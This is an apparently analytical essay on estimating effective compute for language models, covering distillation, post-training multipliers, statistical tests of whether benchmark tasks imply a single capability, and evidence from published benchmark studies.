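In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, which is usually larger. The student learns from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. Those probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the one token that came next.

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter on software progress. That is a gain of about 33 times (1/0.03). Even without counting the compute used to train the teacher, this figure slightly overstates the gain, because BERT's own recipe would have needed less than its full compute to reach 97% of BERT's capability. If it had needed half, the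 gain would be about 17 times.

Including the compute used to train BERT, the teacher, brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, and the gain falls just below 1. The teacher also has to process the student's training text. This adds more than half of the student's own training compute, based on estimates of 2N operations per token for prediction and 6N for training. If the 3% leaves this out, the real figure is nearer 5%.

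A teacher can have many students, so a developer can divide its training compute among them:

C_total = C_student + C_queries + C_teacher / k

Here k is the number of students and C_queries is the compute for running the teacher. Without C_queries, DistilBERT's figures would give a gain of about 8 for each of ten students and about 25 for each of a hundred. A company that already owns a teacher may reasonably ignore the compute used to train it when deciding whether to train another student. Someone estimating the compute needed to reach a capability from scratch should include all of that compute.

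If the calculation leaves out the teacher's compute, it can show a large gain in effective compute with either loss or task scores, so switching between the two measures doesn't solve the problem.

Distillation also breaks the shortcut of multiplying a developer's compute by an efficiency gain. Suppose the best available teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and distillation gives a 33-fold gain. A developer could produce a similar model with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. But spending 10²⁵ FLOP on a student would not produce the equivalent of 3.3 × 10²⁶, because no teacher that good exists. As Epoch AI notes, distillation doesn't give a developer access to higher capabilities at the largest budget so far. If the student can't surpass its teacher, and both the teacher and the reference family use the same recipe, then

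gain ≤ C_teacher / C_student

The limit isn't absolute, because developers can select the teacher's best answers. In a mathematics experiment, *RL's Razor* sampled up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and found a correct one to keep for 96% of the problems. If a teacher solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts, 16 attempts include at least one success 99% of the time, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually gives. The improvement comes from checking the answers and using extra compute to generate them.

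### Separate multipliers for pretraining and post-training

Researchers could keep using loss to measure pretraining and give post-training its own multiplier, measured on tasks. Epoch AI's list of published estimates already labels each one by the stage of training it mainly covers. Separate multipliers would let pretraining researchers keep a precise measure and avoid treating a reasoning model's higher loss as a drop in capability. Researchers would still have to specify a task and an inference budget for the post-training multiplier, since it would be about 10 on GPQA and close to 1 on locating photographs.

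It is tempting to multiply the two. Let C be the base model's training compute and G_pre its gain on loss. Let G_post(x) be the gain on some task from post-training a reference model that took x FLOP to train. The finished model's task-matched effective compute is

C_task = C × G_pre × G_post(C × G_pre)

provided that base models with equal loss get equal scores after the same post-training. Under that condition, the new model performs like a post-trained reference model with compute C × G_pre, and G_post converts that model's score into reference compute. To use a published value of G_post measured at another scale, the gain also has to be the same at both scales.

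Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues partly support the condition about equal loss. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss was a good predictor of scores after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning compute. A billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text showed a similar pattern. But all the chess models learned from the same kind of data, so the experiments don't test whether the condition holds when a recipe changes the data.

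A constant G_post is less plausible. Shen and colleagues fitted the score after reinforcement learning as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL the reinforcement learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount. The slope g increased with T, so models with more pretraining improved faster, except on easy puzzles where scores were already near the maximum. Suppose a reference family gains 20 points from each tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If post-training adds 20 points to a small model and 30 to a large one, its multiplier is 10 for the small model and 32 for the large one.

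The two multipliers also leave out part of the benefit of some improvements. Redwood Research points out that a better mix of pretraining data or training a model to predict several tokens at once can improve task performance more than loss. Loss doesn't measure that extra benefit, and neither does comparing the same model before and after post-training. Researchers could define the second multiplier as C_task / C_loss. The product would then always be correct, but the second multiplier would include every difference between loss and task performance, whatever its cause.

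Distillation can also make the two stages overlap. Ho and Berg decided against estimating the gain from DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model R1, partly because DeepSeek had distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training. Comparing V3 with R1 would understate that benefit, and V3's improvement over an older base model would include part of it.

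## Agreement between tasks as a test for a single quantity

If a single latent quantity determined a model's scores on every task, each task would imply the same effective compute, apart from measurement error. Researchers can check whether the tasks agree, which matters because people often use effective compute as if they do. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension but keeps it as a useful simplification.

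### Why one quantity gives one compute figure

Call the latent quantity S, and suppose that a model's score on task i depends only on S:

Pᵢ = hᵢ(S)

Each hᵢ is strictly increasing, so a model with more S scores higher on every task. The curves can have any shape and can differ between tasks. In the reference family, S rises with training compute, S = r(C), so the family's curve for task i is

gᵢ(C) = hᵢ(r(C))

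Now take a model from another recipe. Its implied compute on task i is

gᵢ⁻¹(Pᵢ) = r⁻¹(hᵢ⁻¹(hᵢ(S))) = r⁻¹(S)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on i, so every task gives the same figure. If the figures differ by more than measurement error can explain, at least one assumption is false. Once researchers have ruled out a badly fitted curve or a leaked test, they have to reject the assumption of a single quantity.

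This test doesn't require knowing S or the functions hᵢ. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* (Titz, 2025) explains that psychologists can't work out how answers to a questionnaire depend on extraversion, because they never observe extraversion itself. AI researchers have an easier problem because they know the compute of their reference models, so they can fit gᵢ directly.

Titz recommends state-trace analysis, which plots one measure against another. If both rise with the same latent variable, the points must lie on a single increasing curve. The same condition applies to effective compute, where the figures from loss and from a task score agree only if every model falls on the reference family's curve.

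This also gives a check that needs no fitted curve. Suppose a new model clearly beats a reference model at recall but clearly loses to it at mathematics. If a single quantity S determined performance on both tasks, the new model would need both more and less S than the reference model, which is impossible.

### Why agreement proves less than disagreement

Suppose reasoning and recall are separate abilities, and scaling up the reference recipe improves both. A reference model trained with 10²³ FLOP will still have an implied compute of 10²³ FLOP on tests of either ability, because its scores are compared with those of other models from the same recipe. Tasks will agree in this way for any model from that recipe, however many separate abilities they measure.

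Agreement between tasks is evidence for a single quantity only if the models were trained in ways that could have made their scores on those tasks diverge. The models should therefore differ in training data, number of experts and amount of reasoning training, since each of these can raise some scores much more than others.

Liu and Jia (2022), in *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, discuss the same problem in psychology. Several latent variables can produce a single increasing curve if the experiment always changes them together, or if both measures depend on them in the same way. Comparing models from one recipe meets the first condition, and comparing two nearly identical tasks meets the second.

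Their own experiment shows how easily this can mislead. They showed 49 students pictures of Asian faces, white faces and the fronts of cars, some upside down, and later tested which pictures the students recognised. When they plotted recognition of one kind of picture against another, a single increasing curve fitted every pair. When they plotted upright pictures against upside-down ones from the same data, no single increasing curve fitted (p = 0.017). Turning a picture upside down harmed recognition of faces more than of cars.

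Even agreement across many recipes shows only that one number is enough for those recipes and tasks. A new training method could still improve one ability without improving another that had always risen with it.

### Three tasks that disagree

Suppose a researcher estimates a model's implied compute from three tasks. Each estimate has a standard error, given in powers of ten, so an error of 0.1 is about 26%.

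| Task | log₁₀ of implied compute | Error | Distance from weighted mean, in errors | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23.0 | 0.1 | −2.7 | 7.1 |
| B | 24.2 | 0.2 | +4.7 | 21.8 |
| C | 23.3 | 0.1 | +0.3 | 0.1 |

If one true value x lies behind all three, the best estimate of it gives each task a weight of 1 divided by its squared error. The weights are 100, 25 and 100, and the weighted mean is

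x = (100 × 23.0 + 25 × 24.2 + 100 × 23.3) / 225 ≈ 23.27

The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared distances from this mean, each measured in units of its own error:

χ² = Σ ((xᵢ − x) / eᵢ)² ≈ 29

A single value doesn't fit all three tasks. Fitting one value to three tasks leaves 2 degrees of freedom, so χ² should be around 2 if the errors are independent and correctly estimated. Chance would then produce a χ² as high as 29 about once in two million tries.

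The result is fairly robust to underestimated errors, since all three would have to be 2.2 times as large before the disagreement stopped being significant at the 5% level. Task B contributes most of the disagreement, so the researcher should check whether its questions leaked into the training data. Even without B, the other two tasks give χ² = 4.5 on 1 degree of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that large only about 3% of the time.

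The researcher could still publish the weighted mean, about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP with a formal error of 17%. That error would be misleading, because task B implies more than eight times as much compute.

It is more useful to estimate how much the tasks really differ. Suppose each task shifts the implied compute by a random amount with standard deviation τ, in addition to the measurement error. With weights wᵢ, a standard estimate is

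τ² = (χ² − degrees of freedom) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ)

Here τ is about 0.45 powers of ten, or a factor of 2.8. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only three tasks, but the difference between tasks that it describes would remain even with more questions.

### Why variance explained can mislead

Many researchers instead look for a single quantity using principal component analysis or a related method, factor analysis. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models and calculates the share of the total variance it explains. A large share can look like proof of a single quantity. For instance, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats a factor that explains 75% of the variance as strong evidence for a general capability.

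A large share is compatible with large disagreements between tasks. Suppose that the log₁₀ of a model's implied compute on a task is the sum of two parts:

- a common part, which is the same for all tasks and varies across models with a standard deviation of 1.5
- a task-specific shift, which is independent for each task and model and has a standard deviation of 0.5

The common part explains 1.5² / (1.5² + 0.5²) = 90% of the variance. But the difference between two tasks' estimates comes only from the shifts, and its standard deviation is 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 powers of ten, or a factor of about 5. For one model in twenty, the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 24.

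The share also depends on which models the researcher includes.

| Standard deviation of the common part | Variance explained | Typical disagreement between two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5-fold |
| 1.5 | 90% | 5-fold |
| 3 | 97% | 5-fold |

Adding very small models to the dataset raises the variance explained by the dominant factor without making the tasks agree any better. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is partly a proxy for model size.

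Medical researchers made the same mistake with correlations. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) compared two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation was 0.94 across 17 people, whom Bland had chosen to cover a wide range. Yet one device could read 80 litres a minute lower than the other, or 76 higher, when most people's readings were between 400 and 650. Within each half of the range, the correlation was lower, though the devices agreed no worse.

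Bland and Altman recommend reporting limits of agreement instead, which bound about 95% of the differences. For measurements on a logarithmic scale, the limits convert into ratios. In the example with 90% of the variance explained, one task's implied compute would be between 1/24 and 24 times the other's.

The unexplained 10% is also ambiguous because principal component analysis, as Kearns points out, has no separate term for measurement error. The remainder can include both noise and real differences between tasks. If it is all noise, a single quantity fits perfectly, so researchers have to compare the remainder with the measurement error. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), one component explains 80% of the variance but leaves a residual three times as large as the typical measurement error.

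### How the reference family can change the ranking

When models have several separate capabilities, the choice of reference family can change which model has more effective compute. A formula in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) shows why. The paper describes each model by a short list of capabilities and assumes that, within a family, each capability is linear in the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how fast each capability improves.

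A task's score, after a transformation that straightens its S-shaped curve, is a weighted sum of the capabilities. For a reference family whose transformed score is w log C + b, a model with transformed score P has an effective compute of

log C_eff = (P − b) / w

On one task, changing the reference family changes w and b in the same way for all models, so their effective compute changes but their order doesn't. The order can change when a researcher averages effective compute over tasks, because each task has its own w. Dividing by a small w magnifies differences in the score, so the average depends most on the tasks where the reference family improves slowly.

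For example, suppose two reference families, F and G, both score 40% in mathematics and recall at 10²³ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raises F's scores by 20 points in mathematics and 10 in recall, and G's by 10 and 20. Model X scores 60% in mathematics and 45% in recall, and model Y scores 45% and 60%. The table gives the log₁₀ of implied compute.

| Model and reference family | Mathematics | Recall | Average |
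|---|---|---|---|
| X against F | 24.00 | 23.50 | 23.75 |
| Y against F | 23.25 | 25.00 | 24.13 |
| X against G | 25.00 | 23.25 | 24.13 |
| Y against G | 23.50 | 24.00 | 23.75 |

Y has more than twice the effective compute of X when measured against family F, but less than half when measured against family G. Weighting each task by its precision doesn't remove this disagreement. If all the scores have equal errors, the tasks where the reference family improves fastest get the most weight, and X then has more effective compute than Y against F but less against G.

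If a single latent quantity determined performance, effective compute would be r⁻¹(S), which rises with S for every reference family, so all families would rank the models in the same order. A reversal in the ranking that is too large for measurement error to explain is therefore evidence of more than one dimension. The dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found is different, because it affects the measured rate of progress even when loss is the only measure.

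### False alarms

Tasks can appear to disagree even when a single quantity explains their scores, often because one task is saturated. On the invented benchmark with a ceiling of 95%, a score of 93% implies 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a change of one standard error in the score changes this estimate by a factor of 1.85. Suppose another task implies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an error of 0.1 powers of ten. The two estimates seem to be 2.5 standard errors apart, but they don't really conflict, because a benchmark score only two standard errors higher would reach the ceiling, where the implied compute is infinite.

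A badly fitted curve can produce false evidence against a single quantity. If a task's curve is wrong by half a power of ten, every model with a similar score gets the same error on that task, so fifty models can look like fifty separate pieces of evidence when they all share one mistake. New benchmarks are especially at risk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that they have few high scores to fix the steep part of the curve, and that its method probably overestimates their difficulty as a result. A reference curve with the same fault would overstate the implied compute of the first model that does well.

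Assuming a relationship is linear when it is curved has a similar effect. Suppose five models, in order of S, score 5%, 50%, 95%, 98% and 99% on an easy test, and 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 50% on a hard one. Both tests rank the models in the same order, and a single quantity could explain all ten scores exactly. Yet the correlation between the two tests is only 0.45, because scores on the easy test level off before scores on the hard one rise much.

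Psychologists face this problem too. They often argue that two abilities are separate because some factor, such as age, affects one task but not another. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many such findings depend on an assumption of linearity and disappear under state-trace analysis.

Some methods avoid choosing a shape in advance. *Refactor Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the scores from one latent dimension, then applies the best-fitting increasing transformation before calculating the variance explained. Liu and Jia fit the best increasing curve through their data and use 10,000 resampled datasets to check whether chance could explain the remaining misfit. Both methods still assume that scores never fall as S rises, so a task on which better models do worse would fail the test even if there were only one quantity.

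When a task's questions leak into the training data, they raise the compute implied by that task but not by the others. A separate ability would produce the same pattern. Testing the models on new questions can distinguish the two.

### False comfort

Tasks can also appear to agree when the abilities behind them differ, most simply because the test is too weak to detect the difference. Suppose two tasks each have an error of 0.3 powers of ten, and the model's true implied compute on them differs by a factor of 5. The difference is only 1.65 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level would miss it about six times in ten. Saturated scores make this worse because their errors are so large that almost any estimates are compatible. A leak can also hide a disagreement if it raises the score on the model's weakest task.

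Errors that the tasks share mostly cancel when a researcher compares two tasks. For example, if one reference model had an unlucky training run, it may score too low on every task, which shifts all the curves together. Suppose each task has a standard error of 0.2, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.75. The standard error of the difference is then 0.14, compared with 0.28 if the errors were independent. A disagreement of 0.4 is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is strong evidence that the tasks disagree. A researcher who ignored the correlation would calculate 1.4 standard errors and conclude that the tasks agree.

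Scores on near-duplicate tasks agree no matter how many latent quantities determine performance. Two reasoning puzzles in Kearns's data, both about looking up attributes in a list, have a rank correlation of 0.93. Including many near-duplicates in a set of tasks can completely hide an ability they don't measure. If a researcher combines nine interchangeable arithmetic tests with one unrelated recall test, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance and contains no information about recall.

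### How to run a sound test

A test that avoids most of these problems would go roughly like this:

1. **Choose varied tasks and recipes.** The tasks should cover abilities that might separate, such as recall, mathematics, programming and reading. The models should come from recipes that differ in data, architecture and post-training, with only one version of each base model. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, for example, repeated an analysis of 96 model configurations with 89 distinct models, because some of the 96 were the same model at different effort settings.

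2. **Set the tolerance before looking at the results.** Bland and Altman stress that how much disagreement matters is a question of judgment. Someone who only wants to know a model's effective compute to the nearest power of ten can tolerate more than someone comparing two optimisers. Fixing the threshold early prevents people from moving it later. One of Zhu's hypotheses required a factor's share to fall by 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and Zhu reported that the hypothesis had failed.

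3. **Check the curves on reference models.** Leave out one reference model at a time, refit each task's curve, and estimate the missing model's compute from its scores. The researcher knows the right answer, so any consistent error on a task must come from its curve. This works only inside the range of the remaining reference models.

4. **Use informative scores.** Two 600-question tests in the middle of the invented benchmark's curve would have a combined sampling error of about 0.08 powers of ten, small enough to detect a twofold disagreement easily. With scores of 93% on both, the error would be about 0.38. Scores near the floor or ceiling should count only as limits.

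5. **Estimate the errors together.** Resample the questions separately for each task, but resample the reference models once for all tasks, so that shared errors stay shared. The chi-squared calculation then has to include the correlations between errors. As a further check, split each task's questions into two halves and calculate the implied compute from each half. If two halves of the same task disagree as much as two different tasks with equally many questions, the data give no sign of separate abilities.

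6. **Report the size of the disagreement.** With enough questions, even a 5% difference becomes statistically significant, though it would hardly matter to anyone. The limits of agreement show whether the difference is large. If they are too uncertain to compare with the tolerance, the result is inconclusive, which is not the same as agreement.

7. **Repeat the test with another reference family.** If the models' order changes by more than the errors allow, one number isn't enough, even if the tasks seemed to agree against the original family.

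8. **Try to predict a missing task.** Zhu leaves out one benchmark at a time, and compares predictions from a single average of the other scores with predictions from several latent dimensions. To avoid giving the more complicated method an unfair advantage, Zhu estimates those dimensions without the models whose scores the method has to predict.

If the tasks disagree, the pattern of disagreement can show what structure the single number misses. For example, if the same models score higher than that number predicts on all the mathematics tests, this suggests a separate mathematical ability. But the disagreement may not fall into a few groups. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the variation that one component missed was real but spread over many small components, so a second number would have captured only a little of it.

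## What benchmark data show about a single quantity

A single number for each model predicts much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores, but the compute implied by a model's scores can still differ by a factor of ten or more from one task to another. These differences are modest among models with similar training recipes and large when one model was trained mostly on code or synthetic text. None of the main studies includes the full agreement test from the previous section. Most were designed to predict scores, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a single quantity can describe performance across tasks.

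### A dominant component across 77 models

Ruan and colleagues collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, ranging from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first principal component of the scores, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

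Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, though the slope and intercept differed between families. The other two components were also generally linear, but fit less closely. Many families contain only three to five models, which makes a high R² easy to get, but the pattern held for families as different as BLOOM, trained on many languages, and StarCoder, trained on code.

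The wide range of model sizes inflates the 80% figure, so a better test is whether the other components improve predictions. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger models on new tasks. They tried one to four components, and three gave the most reliable predictions. Programming ability had a particularly large weight for models acting as agents. If a single quantity determined every score, the extra components would have added only noise.

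### Converting capabilities into Llama 2 compute

Ruan and colleagues also convert a model's capabilities into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match them. They first find the weights β that best predict performance on a task from the components. They then fit a line to the predicted scores of the three Llama 2 models against log compute, and use that line to convert any other model's predicted score into compute.

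Write the reference family's capabilities as ν + θx, where x is log₁₀ of compute. Matching a new model with capabilities S to this family on one task then gives

x_eff = β·(S − ν) / (β·θ)

With only one component, β is a single number and cancels, so every task gives the same figure. With several components it usually doesn't cancel. Suppose the new model has the capabilities of a reference model with log compute x₀, plus a list of differences δ. Then

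x_eff = x₀ + (β·δ) / (β·θ)

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the reference family's first component by 1 and its second by 0.2. A new model matches the reference model trained with 10²³ FLOP on the first component and is 0.5 higher on the second. If both components have a weight of 1 in a task, the new model's effective compute on that task is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the second component's weight is −1 instead, it is 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. Negative weights are normal here because later components contrast some benchmarks with others. The two figures differ 11-fold, even though the new model matches the reference model on the dominant component.

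This conversion therefore gives a separate compute figure for each task. Ruan and colleagues use these figures as the horizontal axis of their plots, not to check whether the figures agree across tasks. The figures come from predicted scores, so they leave out any strength or weakness that the original benchmarks don't measure.

### Three models measured against Llama 2

The scores that Ruan and colleagues published allow a more direct comparison. The table gives rough estimates of implied compute for three models, based on a straight line between the scores of the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on a logarithmic compute scale. Those two models took 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and a score outside the range of their scores gives only a limit on implied compute. XWinograd tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to in several languages.

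| | Llama 65B | CodeLlama 70B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute used | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Implied by HumanEval | 3.4 × 10²³ | above 8.4 × 10²³ | above 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Implied by MMLU | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3.4 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Implied by HellaSwag | 6.2 × 10²³ | 9.4 × 10²² | below 8.4 × 10²² |
| Implied by XWinograd | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | below 8.4 × 10²² |

Llama 65B, the predecessor of Llama 2, has a similar recipe. Its four figures are within a factor of about 4 of each other, and they differ partly because of the crude straight-line fit and sampling error.

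Phi-2, a small Microsoft model trained largely on synthetic text, scored 49% on HumanEval, against 30% for the largest Llama 2 model, but 53% on XWinograd, against 75% for the smallest. Its implied compute on the two tests thus differs by more than a factor of ten, whatever curve is drawn through the Llama 2 models. Ruan and colleagues note that Phi's training compute leaves out the compute used to generate its data. Including it would lower Phi-2's compute-equivalent gain but would not change its implied compute on either test.

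CodeLlama 70B is the clearest evidence that a single quantity can't describe performance on every benchmark, because Meta made it by training Llama 2 70B on another trillion tokens, mostly code. This raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 30% to 55% and lowered its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 87% to 78%. The compute implied by its HellaSwag score fell about ninefold. Leaked HumanEval questions could explain the rise in programming but not the fall in common sense.

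### Families with different strengths

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, build differences between families into the scaling law itself. They assume that a few latent skills determine all benchmark scores, and that skill k of a model from family f is

θ = a(f, k) + a function of parameters and training tokens

The function is the same for all families, but the starting level a(f, k) can differ by family and by skill. This level represents how efficiently a family turns resources into that skill. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions count as separate families, so post-training can raise one skill more than another.

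Different efficiencies lead to different compute-equivalent gains. Suppose two skills both rise by 0.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, and post-training adds 0.6 to the first and 0.1 to the second. The gain is then 10^(0.6/0.3) = 100 on tasks that use only the first skill and about 2 on tasks that use only the second.

The one-skill version of Sloth is close to the single-quantity hypothesis because it relates one skill to each benchmark's scores through a separate increasing curve. Maia Polo and colleagues compared it with versions that had up to four skills, testing how well each version predicted scores for one model family at a time. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results, and on some of its individual benchmarks.

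| | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard v1, average | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Leaderboard v2, average | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K | 11.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| IFEval | 9.9 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 8.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| HellaSwag | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Adding a second skill reduces the average error by about a quarter, but adding a third or fourth helps little or makes the error worse. Most of the improvement is in mathematics, instruction following and knowledge. The one-skill version may also do badly because it assumes that extra parameters and data help every model family equally, whereas Ruan and colleagues let each family improve at its own rate. Still, the errors suggest that at least two quantities are needed for these 12 benchmarks, and there is too little data to tell whether there are more.

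### Does the general factor only reflect model size?

Earlier factor analyses reached different conclusions about the number of capabilities. Kearns recounts that one study found three factors among 29 models, and another found a strong general factor among 591. Kearns suspected that such general factors mostly reflect model size, and tested this on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning puzzles.

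An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then transformed the scores to straighten their S-shaped relation to ability, and added the number of parameters as a cause of each capability. With these changes, the analysis found three factors instead, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

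The results only partly support this. When Kearns applied only the transformation, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation was enough to break up the dominant factor without any information about size. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the agreement between model rankings on different tasks remained.

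The three factors may not reflect separate abilities. They begin to rise at different model sizes, and the third, which covers puzzles with many steps, appears mainly in the largest models. A single quantity could produce a similar pattern if some puzzles were harder than others, although the transformation should remove much of that effect. The factors can also correlate with one another, so an even split of the variance doesn't rule out a common cause.

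Kearns also compared the new method with principal components by leaving out one task at a time and predicting its highest scores. The average squared error on the transformed scores was 1.16 for the new method and 1.47 for principal components, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Both did much better than size alone, which had an error of 3.56. Models of the same size therefore differ in ways that carry over from one task to another, which is consistent with either one ability or several related ones. Because Kearns used parameters instead of compute, the results can't be used to work out how much reference compute any model is equivalent to.

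### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes from the start that one number is enough. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

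An old and a new benchmark can be put on the same scale if some models have scores on both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 2, and the old one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on the old benchmark has a capability of about 1. If it scores 12% on the new one, the new benchmark has a difficulty of about 2. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of about 2, even if it was never tested on the old one, where it would have scored about 98%. The index can therefore compare models whose useful scores come from entirely different tests.

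The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary. In the paper, the commonsense benchmark WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Epoch AI scales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The fit is fairly good, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this correlation is automatic because the benchmarks are inputs to the index. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

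The gaps between actual and predicted scores (residuals) are more informative about separate abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability value predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different abilities.

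A residual of a few points can correspond to a large difference in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute by C = k ln(compute) + constant, with k averaging about 0.17 across three Llama families. The compute implied by one benchmark therefore differs from the compute implied by the index by a factor of

exp((logit(actual score) − logit(predicted score)) / (α_b × k))

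where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model that scores 60% when the index predicts 50% has about 3.3 times as much implied compute on that benchmark. With a slope of 1, the factor is about 11. A one-number model can predict scores well enough for many purposes and still leave large disagreements in effective compute.

The index gives each model only one effective compute figure, which depends on the reference family. A capability difference of 0.5 corresponds to about 12 times as much compute using Llama 2's k, and about 65 times as much using Llama 3.1's.

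### Epoch's second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a second, weaker pattern in benchmark data. The analysis covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and uses scores from similar models to fill in missing ones. The first principal component gives positive weight to the benchmarks that dominate it and captures about half the variance. This share may be lower than in Ruan and colleagues' data partly because recent models differ less in overall ability.

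The second component has positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 is at the opposite end. Epoch AI compared the component with components computed from random data and found it only borderline significant. However, it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and other work by agents, which makes it more believable.

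Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

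In the contingent world, a single figure for effective compute would describe models well only while developers kept improving all abilities together. If a company concentrated on one ability, no single figure would fit its model. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries is stronger evidence, though that training could also improve other abilities.

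Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low value on its general index despite being very capable in its field. Its separate software engineering index addresses this for one field, and reverses the order of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. But the gaps between the two models were only 2 and 3 points on the two indices, and the error margin on a single model's general index value can be about that large, so this reversal alone is weak evidence of two dimensions.

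### Limits that stay still and limits that move

Better recipes have also raised some scores much more than others at the same compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of published models exceed at each level of compute, then checked whether it changed between successive periods. It stayed almost the same on BBH, MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. It rose on the hardest MATH problems and somewhat less on IFEval.

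The best later recipes therefore have a compute-equivalent gain close to 1 on four benchmarks and above 1 in mathematics, measured against an earlier period's limit. Different curve shapes can't explain this, because if a single quantity had improved at fixed compute, all six limits should have risen, except any that were already flat.

Small models show the same pattern. At 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro over the period covered by the data. The leaderboard limits at 10²⁴ FLOP are 54% on the MATH problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, so the best recent 13-billion-parameter models have an implied compute far above 10²⁴ FLOP in mathematics but slightly below it on MMLU-Pro. The top models on the two benchmarks may be different, so this comparison describes what recipes can achieve, not any one model.

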